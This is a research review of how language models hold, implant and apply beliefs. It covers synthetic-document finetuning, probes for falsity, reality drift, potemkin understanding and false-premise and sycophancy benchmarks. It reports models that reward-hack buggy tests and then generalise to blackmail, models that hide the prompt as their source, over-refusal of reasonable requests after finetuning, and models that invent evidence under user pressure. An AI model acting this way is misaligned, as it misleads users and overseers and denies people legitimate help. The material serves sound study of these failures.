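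Next, they rewarded the model for passing coding tests that contained errors, which taught it to cheat. Models that learn to cheat like this can also start to behave badly elsewhere, for instance by blackmailing people. The documents did not break this link between cheating and other bad behaviour. Models trained on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of bad behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without them. Stating the documents' view in the prompt during the coding training did stop the bad behaviour from spreading.

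Documents that created a new association between cheating and particular ethical views did influence later behaviour as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that the method does not easily override associations a model already has. They implanted a value judgment, so the result may not hold for definitions. Like the gravity case, though, it suggests that a model can keep its old knowledge beneath an implanted belief.

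### Looking for signs of falsity inside the network

A model might act as if a claim were true but still represent it as false. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations for 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects. For most facts outside the egregious group, the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. It did the same for prompted models, even though they often abandoned the claim when challenged. A "true" classification from this kind of probe is therefore weak evidence that a model will maintain a claim when challenged.

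In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the post-cutoff ones and three of the five pre-cutoff ones.

Detecting a falsehood in this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and the probe may have responded to those words. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that finetuning on a narrow subject leaves traces that researchers can use to identify the subject. A probe could respond to such traces without measuring truth.

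#### Reading doubt as words

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, described a more direct measure of belief while trying to avoid a new finetuning run for every false fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a marked part of the prompt. Then they put a false fact the model had never seen in the same place. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source.

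On simple questions, this belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The new fact was in the context each time, so the rise doesn't mean that learning one falsehood makes a model believe others. Part of the rise came from a change in how the model reported its source. In a smaller test, the original model acted on the false fact in 30% of answers but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, learned to act on about 90% of the facts but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so a user could usually see where such an answer came from.

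Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens to test whether the model represented the facts as false. The lens translates the activations in a middle layer into the words those activations would make the model more likely to produce. The researchers counted how many of the top ten words were on a list of English and Chinese terms such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The table gives the average count just after the model had read the fact, before it began to answer.

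| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | Another false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe marked facts | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe marked facts | New and false | 0.013 |

The original model's activations distinguished true facts from false ones without the model being asked to check them. This suggests that a model can do the comparison step of a rejection as it reads. Finetuning on a false fact removed this signal for that fact. The signal for other false facts was also weaker than in the original model, though the averages for the two models may not cover the same facts.

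A low count may mean that training changed what the model treats as true, or only that it suppressed words of doubt, which the synthetic documents avoid. The second is a real concern because the count also fell for false statements outside the marked part of the prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Refitting the lens to each trained model gave similar results, so a poor fit does not explain the drop. The lens would also miss any doubt that did not take the form of a listed word.

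The readout distinguishes between models better than it distinguishes between individual facts. Sutradhar and Roger told the models twice that they were wrong about each of 80 false facts, and recorded how often the models still asserted each one. In the model trained on marked facts, the readout barely correlated with how often the model still asserted a fact (0.03). After further training that rewarded the model for using the facts without mentioning the prompt, the correlation was −0.37, so the model tended to assert a fact less often when its activations showed more doubt. But the researchers acknowledge that this reward may also have taught the model to hide its source without changing its beliefs.

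### Telling real things from invented ones

Implanting one false fact can also affect a model's judgment of things that the documents never mention. Sutradhar and Roger gave models the text "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is" and measured the probability of each possible next word. Orrenite is an invented mineral. For an entity $e$, the score is

$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

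The separation is the difference between the average for 24 invented things and the average for 24 real things of the same types. A separation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

| Model | Real things | Invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to believe marked facts | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

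The second row averages 25 models, each finetuned on a different fact. They still recognised famous fiction such as Hogwarts, though separation fell from 0.992 to 0.925. They had trouble with unfamiliar names, which a deceptive document is likely to contain. A model that gives an invented company or mineral a one-in-three chance of being real may be slower to question a report about it. Scores on three standard benchmarks hardly changed, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the damage.

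The test comes from *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, in which Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call the damage "reality drift". They found more severe drift after training Qwen3-14B on documents that described hidden behaviours, such as promoting itself, instead of single facts. The probability it assigned to the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, being real rose from 3% to 53%, and the probability for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%.

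A second measure, a truth probe that Nutter and colleagues applied to the same models, gave a less clear result. The separation between real and made-up things also shrank, but mainly because the average for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while the average for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. The word test may also overstate how often a model would call an unknown name real, because it forces a choice between "real" and "fictional" and doesn't let the model answer that it has never heard of the name.

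The researchers suspect that the documents disrupt post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They therefore finetuned the version of the model from before that stage and added the resulting change in weights, $\Delta$, to the finished assistant:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + \Delta$$

In a test with five false facts, this avoided 73% of the drift on made-up things. The model believed the false facts slightly less, scoring 82 instead of 93.

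Putting a tag in front of each document, as in Slocum and colleagues' recipe, also helps. In the models trained on hidden behaviours, the tag cut the average probability the models gave to made-up things being real from 58.8% to 27.7%, but also weakened the behaviours the documents were supposed to teach. Slocum and colleagues did not run the test on their own models, so some of the false beliefs that survived their critique test may reflect a general loss of scepticism as well as the implanted fact.

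## Asking released models to define a concept and then apply it

The model that had learned a false law of gravity used the law in calculations but rejected it when asked for a critique. Released models can be inconsistent in a similar way without anyone implanting a false fact. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o. The model correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes the first line with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied "soft" where the poem needed a rhyme for "out". It then recognised that the two words don't rhyme.

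### Why exams work for people

An exam covers only a few of the possible questions about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that it can still test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake.

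To make this precise, let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, including definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each piece as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone $S$ is a smallest set of texts for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

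So a person who gets the keystone right must have understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets the keystone right but $f \neq f^*$. The name comes from Potemkin villages, fake façades that hide the lack of anything behind them. In this example, the keystone is the definition alone:

| Text | Correct | Person who believes 5-8-5 | Model with potemkin understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
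| "A haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A 5-7-5 poem | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A 5-8-5 poem | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model accepts the definition and also accepts a poem that the definition rules out. If models can do this, a good exam score doesn't show that they have understood the concept.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objects that people can also memorise a definition without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by requiring a model to define a concept and classify several examples correctly before testing it on ten more. The stricter requirement improved results only modestly. So even if their argument about people is too strong, a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could apply the concept.

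### How often the models failed

The benchmark covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define each concept, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then gave the models three tasks.

- **Classification:** decide whether an example is an instance of the concept.
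- **Generation:** write an example that also meets some extra conditions.
- **Editing:** change an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one.

The potemkin rate is the rate of failure on concepts that the model had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The researchers doubled the classification figure so that 1 would mean guessing, which makes it look worse than the other two. A rate of 0.55 means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong. (In the conference version, Mancoridis and colleagues print 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but the figures for the seven models are the same and average 0.55.)

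The next table removes the doubling and averages the seven models' error rates within each subject.

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The 71% probably reflects the extra conditions more than the models' grasp of the concepts. One task required a game with three actions per player, an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where no player can gain without another losing) and no repeated payoffs. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still fail to find numbers that fit. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game theory generation task but misclassified only 18% of the game theory examples.

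Classification comes closest to rejecting a false claim, because some of the examples are not instances of the concept. For literary techniques and game theory, each concept had five true examples and five false ones. The researchers don't report separate results for true and false examples, so the errors could come from accepting false examples, rejecting true ones, or both. With equal numbers of each, a model with an overall error rate of 27.5% could have accepted anywhere from none to 55% of the false examples, with the rest of its errors being true examples it rejected.

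### Labels and the missing human comparison

The labels for psychological biases are the easiest to dispute. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, had three psychologists judge whether each post showed a particular bias, and used the majority view as the correct answer. The LessWrong post calls this method "very...unorthodox". Whether a stranger's complaint shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion. The psychologists were also given the definition of the concept, while the classification question gave the models only its name. The 35% error rate may therefore include some reasonable disagreement.

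Four of the twelve literary techniques depend on syllables, stress or rhyme, which are hard for a model that processes text as tokens. A model that miscounts syllables may still apply other definitions well.

The post also halves all the rates, on the grounds that doubling inflates them. But the researchers doubled only the classification rates, so the 40% for generation and editing needs no such correction.

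A more serious gap is that nobody gave people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and they print examples. Selected examples can't show how often people would fail, especially on the harder game theory tasks. The critic guesses that people would fail less often than the models and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

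### Asking a model to judge its own work

A model might fail because it has a slightly wrong but stable idea of a concept, or because its answers conflict with each other. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate conversation, they asked each model whether each of its examples was an instance of the concept.

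In 32% of cases, GPT-4o's verdict contradicted what it had set out to write. The rate was about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and under 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and it averaged 11% across all nine models. (The paper again reports doubled figures, here 0.64, 0.61, 0.03 and 0.22.) The test needs no human labels, but it can't detect when a model writes a bad example and then approves it.

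The researchers also built an automated procedure that works for any subject.

1. Give the model a question from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, and continue only if it answers correctly.
2. Have it write five more questions about the same concept.
3. Have it answer each one, then write a version of the answer with a subtle error.
4. In a separate prompt, have it grade the answers.

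The models graded about 31% of these answers wrongly, which the paper reports as a potemkin rate of 0.62. In one example, a model correctly answered that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, then marked its own answer wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound because a model that rejects its own answer must have been wrong in either the answer or the rejection, while wrong answers it approves aren't counted. This reasoning applies to the 31%, not to the doubled figure. It also treats every slip as a failure to understand. The grading prompt required all the reasoning in an answer to be correct, so one faulty step could cause a rejection. If an attempt to add an error left the answer correct, an accurate grade would count as a failure.

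Reasoning models did much better at judging their own examples, but not at this test. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, misgraded 25% of answers, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering. A strict grader that reasons at length may find more faults, including some that don't exist.

### Making answers and verdicts agree

Two years earlier, *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models judge their own answers correct. ChatGPT, for example, answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, then called "7+8=15" false.

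A model that always says "correct" would seem perfectly consistent. To prevent this, Li and colleagues sometimes asked for a deliberately wrong answer, which the model then had to reject. In other tasks, they had it choose between two options in random order. Guessing would score 50% either way. GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time on average, with scores ranging from 52.0% on a task with conflicting instructions to 95.3% on trivia. The trivia test was easy because GPT-4 wrote one correct answer and one misleading answer, then only had to pick the correct one rather than judge a single claim in isolation.

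The researchers then trained Alpaca-30B, an open model, to be more consistent. They collected its answers and verdicts, kept only the pairs in which the two agreed, finetuned the model on those and repeated the process. No one had to label any answer as right or wrong. After three rounds, average consistency rose from 65.1% to 94.1%. Training on all the pairs, including those that disagreed, didn't help.

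The model's accuracy improved much less on trivia:

| Alpaca-30B on trivia | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and verdicts agree | 79.9% | 96.4% |
| Answers correct | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Verdicts correct | 65.4% | 69.6% |

The model had mostly learned to give consistent answers, whether or not they were right. Accuracy rose more on some other tasks, such as arithmetic. For someone checking documents, inconsistency is a useful warning sign, since a model that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. But a model with a firmly implanted false belief could be perfectly consistent.

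### Comparing whole rankings

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, apply a stricter standard by comparing a model's answers and verdicts on many possible claims, not only on the answer the model would choose. In one example, the small model Gemma-2-2B gives "fruit" as its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", but answers no when asked whether olives are fruit.

Each claim gets two scores. If $p$ is the probability that the model begins its answer with the word in question, here "fruit", the scores are

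$$l_G = \log\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad \text{and} \qquad l_V = \log\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}$$

The generator score $l_G$ reflects how readily the model would write the claim, and the validator score $l_V$ reflects how readily the model would accept it. Rodriguez and colleagues measure the gap between generation and verification by the correlation between the two scores, where 100 is a perfect correlation.

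Their training method takes pairs of claims and teaches the model to rank its verdicts in the same order as its answers. Let $a$ be the probability of "Yes" for the claim the model is more likely to write, and $b$ the probability for the other claim. In the simplest version, the loss that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\log a - \log b) = -\log\frac{a}{a+b}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.8$, the verdicts are in the wrong order and the loss is 0.96. Swapping the two values reduces it to 0.49.

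Category claims such as "A poodle is a mammal" are close to definitions. On these, Gemma-2-2B changed as follows.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all claims | 76.4 | 94.2 |
| Correlation over true claims only | 54.8 | 87.5 |
| Correlation over false claims only | 45.1 | 89.0 |
| Chance that a true claim gets a higher verdict score than a false one | 97.0% | 93.5% |

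The training nearly closed the gap, but the verdicts became slightly worse at separating true claims from false ones. This can happen because the formula does not depend on whether a claim is true. If a model readily repeats a common misconception, this training will also make it more willing to accept that misconception.

Correlation rose by an average of 31.8 points across models and tasks, which Rodriguez and colleagues report in the abstract as closing the gap "by 31.8%". The loss of accuracy was severe for Gemma on trivia, although they describe it as mild. On that task, Gemma's correlation over correct answers rose from 19.4 to 56.8, while the share of correct answers it accepted fell from 63.7% to 39.8%.

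The benefit sometimes carried over to other tasks. Training on category claims raised Gemma's correlation on synonyms by 13.4 points, but training on trivia lowered its correlation on category claims by 20.3 points.

### Newer models

Since the potemkin study, papers on other subjects have also found gaps between stating knowledge and using it. *CORE* (2025) reports that models could usually recite a mathematical concept correctly but did not use it to solve exercises. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares direct questions about what people in a story know or believe with questions that require using that information. The size of the gap varied with the model and task, and either worked examples in the prompt or further training recovered some of the lost accuracy.

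Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, directly tested whether models reject false definitions. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing key words. They asked six models whether each definition was correct. The last column averages the two rates before it.

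| Model | True definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56% |

GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected almost every definition, so it was the best at rejecting false ones but the worst overall. Opus 4.6 tended to accept definitions instead. In a sample of false definitions it accepted, it had identified the fault in 62% of cases.

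However, the test has a serious flaw, because the prompt as printed includes the definition but not the term it defines. For example, one definition describes a variable that sets a neural network's structure and the way it trains. No one can judge whether that is correct without the term, "hyperparameter", so a model's refusal to accept it is reasonable. Some of the "false" versions are also acceptable as loose definitions. The low acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence that the models had not learned the terms.

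One failure involved standby redundancy, which the standard defines as using spare parts that stay inactive until "a failure occurs in a primary element". When Ejaz and colleagues deleted "in a primary element", GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted the shortened definition, but put the missing phrase back in its explanation. The model had recalled the right definition but used it to repair the faulty one instead of rejecting it. It could accept a misleading document that leaves out a crucial condition in the same way.

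The most recent evidence suggests that at least one leading model has largely overcome the difficulty of applying what it knows. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) wrote harder versions of Korean exam questions that still required the same knowledge. Some asked whether a case met the conditions of a single rule, and others asked which of several competing rules applied. These are the scores of four of the eight models on questions derived from the same 30 originals.

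| Model | One rule | Competing rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.3% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.7% | 58.3% |
| A.X K1 | 51.7% | 21.7% |

The sample of thirty originals is small, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 showed the same pattern across all 287 questions. The scores probably understate how well models do on ordinary questions, because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that a weaker model had answered incorrectly. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the questions, which may have favoured another OpenAI model.

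When the researchers put the relevant facts in the prompt, every model except the weakest scored at least 83% on the single-rule questions. On questions with competing rules, scores ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Explaining how the rules relate added 3 to 15 points, so many of the remaining errors came from applying the rules rather than recalling them. Every question included a correct option, so no model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, had to object to the question itself.

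## Questions that contain a false premise

A question such as "Why does insulin raise blood sugar?" assumes something false, so a good reply has to object to the premise. A model that answers as if the premise were true may lack the correct fact or fail to use it. To tell which, researchers have to test the same fact twice, once by asking about it directly and once with a question that assumes it is false.

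### The same claim, asked and assumed

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, did this with the positions of four German parties. They took the facts from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official voting guide in which parties state whether they agree with a list of claims. The far-right AfD, for example, supports permanent border controls between EU countries. The researchers asked three kinds of question about each fact, all in German:

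- **Direct, true:** Is it true that the AfD is in favour of these controls?
- **Direct, false:** Is it true that the AfD is not in favour of them?
- **Loaded:** Did voters resent the fact that the AfD is not in favour of them?

The loaded question asks about voters and assumes the false claim without asking about it. The researchers wrote 882 loaded questions and 147 direct questions of each kind. They collected three replies to each question from three models released in 2024 and judged the replies by hand.

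| Model | True claim confirmed when asked | False claim denied when asked | False claim rejected as a premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 43.1% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.7% | 50.2% | 20.7% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because both concern false claims. GPT-4o denied a false claim 25 points less often when the question assumed it was true than when it was asked about the claim directly. Comparing the first column with the last would double that gap, but much of the difference would come from GPT-4o's tendency to answer yes. Llama's accuracy on the direct questions was close to chance, so its results are weak evidence about whether it failed to use knowledge it had.

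The researchers also sorted the facts by how many of the six direct replies were correct. A model that always answered yes would get three right, so six out of six is good evidence that the model has stored the fact. Even on those facts, GPT-4o rejected the false premise in all three replies for only 52.7% of the loaded questions. It did much worse on facts it nearly always got wrong, accepting the premise all three times in 85.4% of cases.

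The models may have rejected some false premises without knowing they were false. GPT-4o challenged false premises about the AfD unusually often, even when its direct answers showed little knowledge of the party's position. Lachenmaier and colleagues collected replies to loaded questions with true premises but did not analyse them, so the study can't show how often the models would have objected to those too. They also counted "I don't know" as a rejection, which suits their interest in conversation but is too generous for testing whether a model uses a stored fact.

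### One drug under two names

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a fact much closer to a definition. Many drugs have both a generic name and a brand name. Acetaminophen and Tylenol, for instance, are the same drug, so a request to explain why one is safer than the other makes no sense. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that all five models they tested could match such names almost perfectly.

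The researchers chose 50 drugs, from very common to rare, and asked each model to write a persuasive letter. In the main version, the letter had to tell people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and to take the generic instead. The researchers then tried two additions to the prompt. One gave the model permission to refuse and encouraged it to look for a logical flaw, and the other told it to recall how the brand and generic names were related.

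| Model | Refused the ordinary request | Refused with both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 of 50 | at least 33 of 50 |

Permission to refuse alone led GPT-4 to turn down 32 requests and GPT-4o 31, but it had little effect on the Llama models. With both additions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also gave the right reason in all 47 refusals. Llama 3 8B mostly refused without explaining that the two drugs were the same.

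Chen and colleagues write in their methods that the second addition tells the model to recall the relationship, but in their discussion they write that they told the models outright that both names meant the same drug. The second description would mean that the fact was already in context, so the models did not have to recall it.

The request is also less absurd than it looks, because a brand-name drug and its generic share an active ingredient but can differ in their other ingredients, and one maker's batch can be contaminated. A few compliant letters might therefore be defensible, but this hardly explains why the model complied 50 times out of 50.

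#### Finetuning and its cost

The researchers next finetuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 such requests, each paired with a good refusal written by an OpenAI model that had received both additions. They then tested the two models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set.

| | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused before finetuning | 12% | 30% |
| Refused after finetuning | 100% | 99% |
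| Gave the right reason after finetuning | 79% | 70% |

After finetuning, the models also refused more requests that treated two names for the same singer, writer or place as names for different ones. So the finetuning taught them something more general than a list of drugs, and it didn't need to add new facts because the models already had the names.

To check for excessive refusal, Chen and colleagues wrote 20 reasonable requests, half of them based on real drug recalls. The finetuned GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama with 12. A model that refuses a quarter or two-fifths of reasonable requests would annoy most users, and some of the refused requests may have been warnings that people needed. The researchers' conclusion that finetuning did not cause over-refusal is therefore too generous, even though, as they note, the models always explained their refusals.

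After finetuning, the average of the rates for bad and good requests, calculated as in the hormone test at the start, was 88% for GPT-4o mini and 80% for Llama. Even if both models had accepted all 20 good requests before finetuning, their averages would have been only 56% and 65%. The finetuning therefore made both models better at telling the two kinds of request apart, though 20 good requests are too few to measure accurately how often it leads them to reject good ones.

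### Not noticing, or noticing and going along

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favor agreement with its user over accuracy. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* traces it to training on human ratings of a model's replies, and to models seeming more helpful when they treat the user as right. Chen and colleagues call their models sycophantic because they could demonstrably identify the premise as false but still went along with it.

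Their experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that the models could match the names when asked. It doesn't show that they noticed the conflict while writing the letters. A model that never recalled the link between the names would write the same letter as one that recalled the link but suppressed it. In the terms used earlier, the first model fails at recall or comparison, and the second fails only at output.

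Permission to refuse supplied no fact about the drugs, so its effect suggests that at least GPT-4 and GPT-4o had noticed the false premise and gone along with it. But the same prompt also suggested that the request might contain a flaw, which could have led the models to make a comparison they would not otherwise have made. A model that doesn't notice a false premise needs a prompt or training that makes it check, while one that notices and goes along needs training that rewards it for objecting.

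Newer models can also state a fact in one conversation and give an answer that conflicts with it in another. Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026), in *From Mutation to Medication*, gave ten models short descriptions of cancer patients and asked whether a proposed drug suited the patient's genetic alteration. A public database listed the alteration as making the tumour resistant to the drug in 312 cases and sensitive to it in 418 control cases. For the resistance cases, the researchers also asked seven of the models directly, in separate conversations, whether the alteration was linked to resistance. The table shows how often four of the models endorsed the drug.

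| Model | Sensitive controls | All resistance cases | Resistance cases where it had stated the resistance | Resistance cases where it had said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.1% | 23.7% | 9.9% | 58.9% |
| o4-mini | 61.7% | 21.8% | 9.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 54.2% | 60.5% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.8% | 72.4% | 78.3% | 20.7% |

Claude Opus 5 and o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, usually gave recommendations consistent with what they had stated. The two older models endorsed the drug more often after stating that the tumour would resist it than after answering that they did not know. A tendency to answer yes could produce this pattern, since "yes, it is linked to resistance" and "yes, the drug is suitable" both agree with the question.

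The researchers then reminded each model of its earlier conclusion and asked about the drug again. Where a model had stated the resistance, this reminder cut its endorsements to between 0% and 3.5%. But when the researchers falsely told the models that they had concluded the opposite, GPT-4o endorsed the drug in 95.2% of those same cases, while Claude Opus 5 did so in only 17.6%. The reminder seems to have worked mainly because the models defer to any conclusion attributed to them, rather than because it helped them use what they know. Writing down the relevant fact before a verdict, which helped in several earlier experiments, may partly work in the same way. If so, it would be safe only when the fact written down is correct.

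Qwen 2.5 7B endorsed the drug in 81.4% of the resistance cases and 82.3% of the controls, so there is no sign that it took the alteration into account. The databases also disagree with each other. In the 41 cases where a second database confirmed the resistance, four models endorsed the drug at most 2.4% of the time, so many of the apparent failures may be cases on which experts would differ. No clinicians answered the same questions for comparison.

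### From a neutral question to a demand

Requests can presuppose a false claim more or less strongly. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) put each of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into five kinds of request. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile, the user in the first and mildest request asked the model to verify it. In the second, the user had heard the claim. In the third, the user called it widely accepted and wanted evidence. In the fourth, the user wanted help with an article confirming it, and in the fifth, the user demanded a full report confirming it.

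The researchers ran the same models with reasoning on and with it off or minimal. Another model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim. The table shows the results for the two ends of the scale.

| Model | Reasoning | False claims challenged: neutral question | False claims challenged: demand | True claims supported: neutral question | True claims supported: demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
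| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Off | 82.9% | 45.3% | 80.4% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 84.0% | 58.8% | 80.3% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Minimal | 79.2% | 54.3% | 66.6% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Medium | 79.2% | 63.3% | 68.6% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | Off | 73.2% | 46.5% | 70.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | On | 78.9% | 52.9% | 66.9% | 87.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Off | 72.7% | 15.5% | 46.8% | 75.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Medium | 78.8% | 29.6% | 63.8% | 81.2% |

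When the user demanded a report, every model challenged far fewer false claims and supported more true ones, so most of the change came from models agreeing more readily. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, challenges to false claims fell by 25 points, but the average over true and false claims fell only from 82% to 75%. The average for GPT-OSS 20B with reasoning fell much more, from 71% to 55%, so under pressure it could barely tell true claims from false ones.

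The neutral question directly tests whether the model knows a claim is false. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning failed to challenge 16% of false claims when asked neutrally, probably because it didn't know the facts or had them wrong. When given a demand instead, it failed to challenge 41%. The extra 25 points are failures to apply knowledge that the same model could apply in response to the neutral question, although the study compares averages and doesn't track individual claims across requests.

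#### What reasoning changed

Sathyanathan and colleagues report that reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26–42% of false claims across the five kinds of request. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini on neutral questions about false claims, but it added 14 and 9 points, respectively, when the user demanded a report. These models needed little reasoning to recall the facts, and reasoning mostly helped them stick to those facts under pressure from the user.

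Reasoning did not always help. When the user asked for an article, Gemini 2.5 Flash challenged 73.6% of false claims without reasoning and 68.1% with it. Reasoning models also gave fewer neutral replies, so their mistakes sounded more certain.

The researchers read 240 replies from GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B that supported false claims, along with the reasoning behind them. In 57%, the reasoning expressed doubt. In 43%, it picked out supporting information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. Around 12% of the replies invented evidence, nearly always for an article or report.

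These traces are the best evidence in this section that models notice a problem and go along with it anyway. They don't prove this in every case, since a model can express doubt without having recalled the right fact. In most of the doubtful traces, the model made small factual errors while gathering support and carried them into its answer, which looks more like failed recall than sycophancy. Both failures seem to occur, sometimes in the same reply.

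A demand for a report is partly a writing task. People ask for one-sided text on purpose, for a debate or a novel, and a model could reasonably write it if it added a warning. A language model wrote the requests for most of the claims, so they may differ from what real users type.

### A hundred nonsense questions

BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, tests whether models object to questions that make no sense. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* quotes one that asks how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings to attribute to the font weight of its invoices and how much to the colours of its financial dashboards. The second version has 100 questions, with 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics, according to the project's description, *BullshitBench v2*. The questions use 13 techniques, including citing frameworks that don't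 exist and applying real mechanisms where they don't belong.

Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade each reply.

| Grade | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Green | Identifies the question as incoherent and declines to engage |
| Amber | Points out some problems but still works with the premise |
| Red | Answers confidently as if the question made sense |

The main score is the share of green replies. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, lists results for 88 configurations. The newest use GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, which predate the leading models of late 2026.

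| Model | Green replies |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, several agents | 67% |
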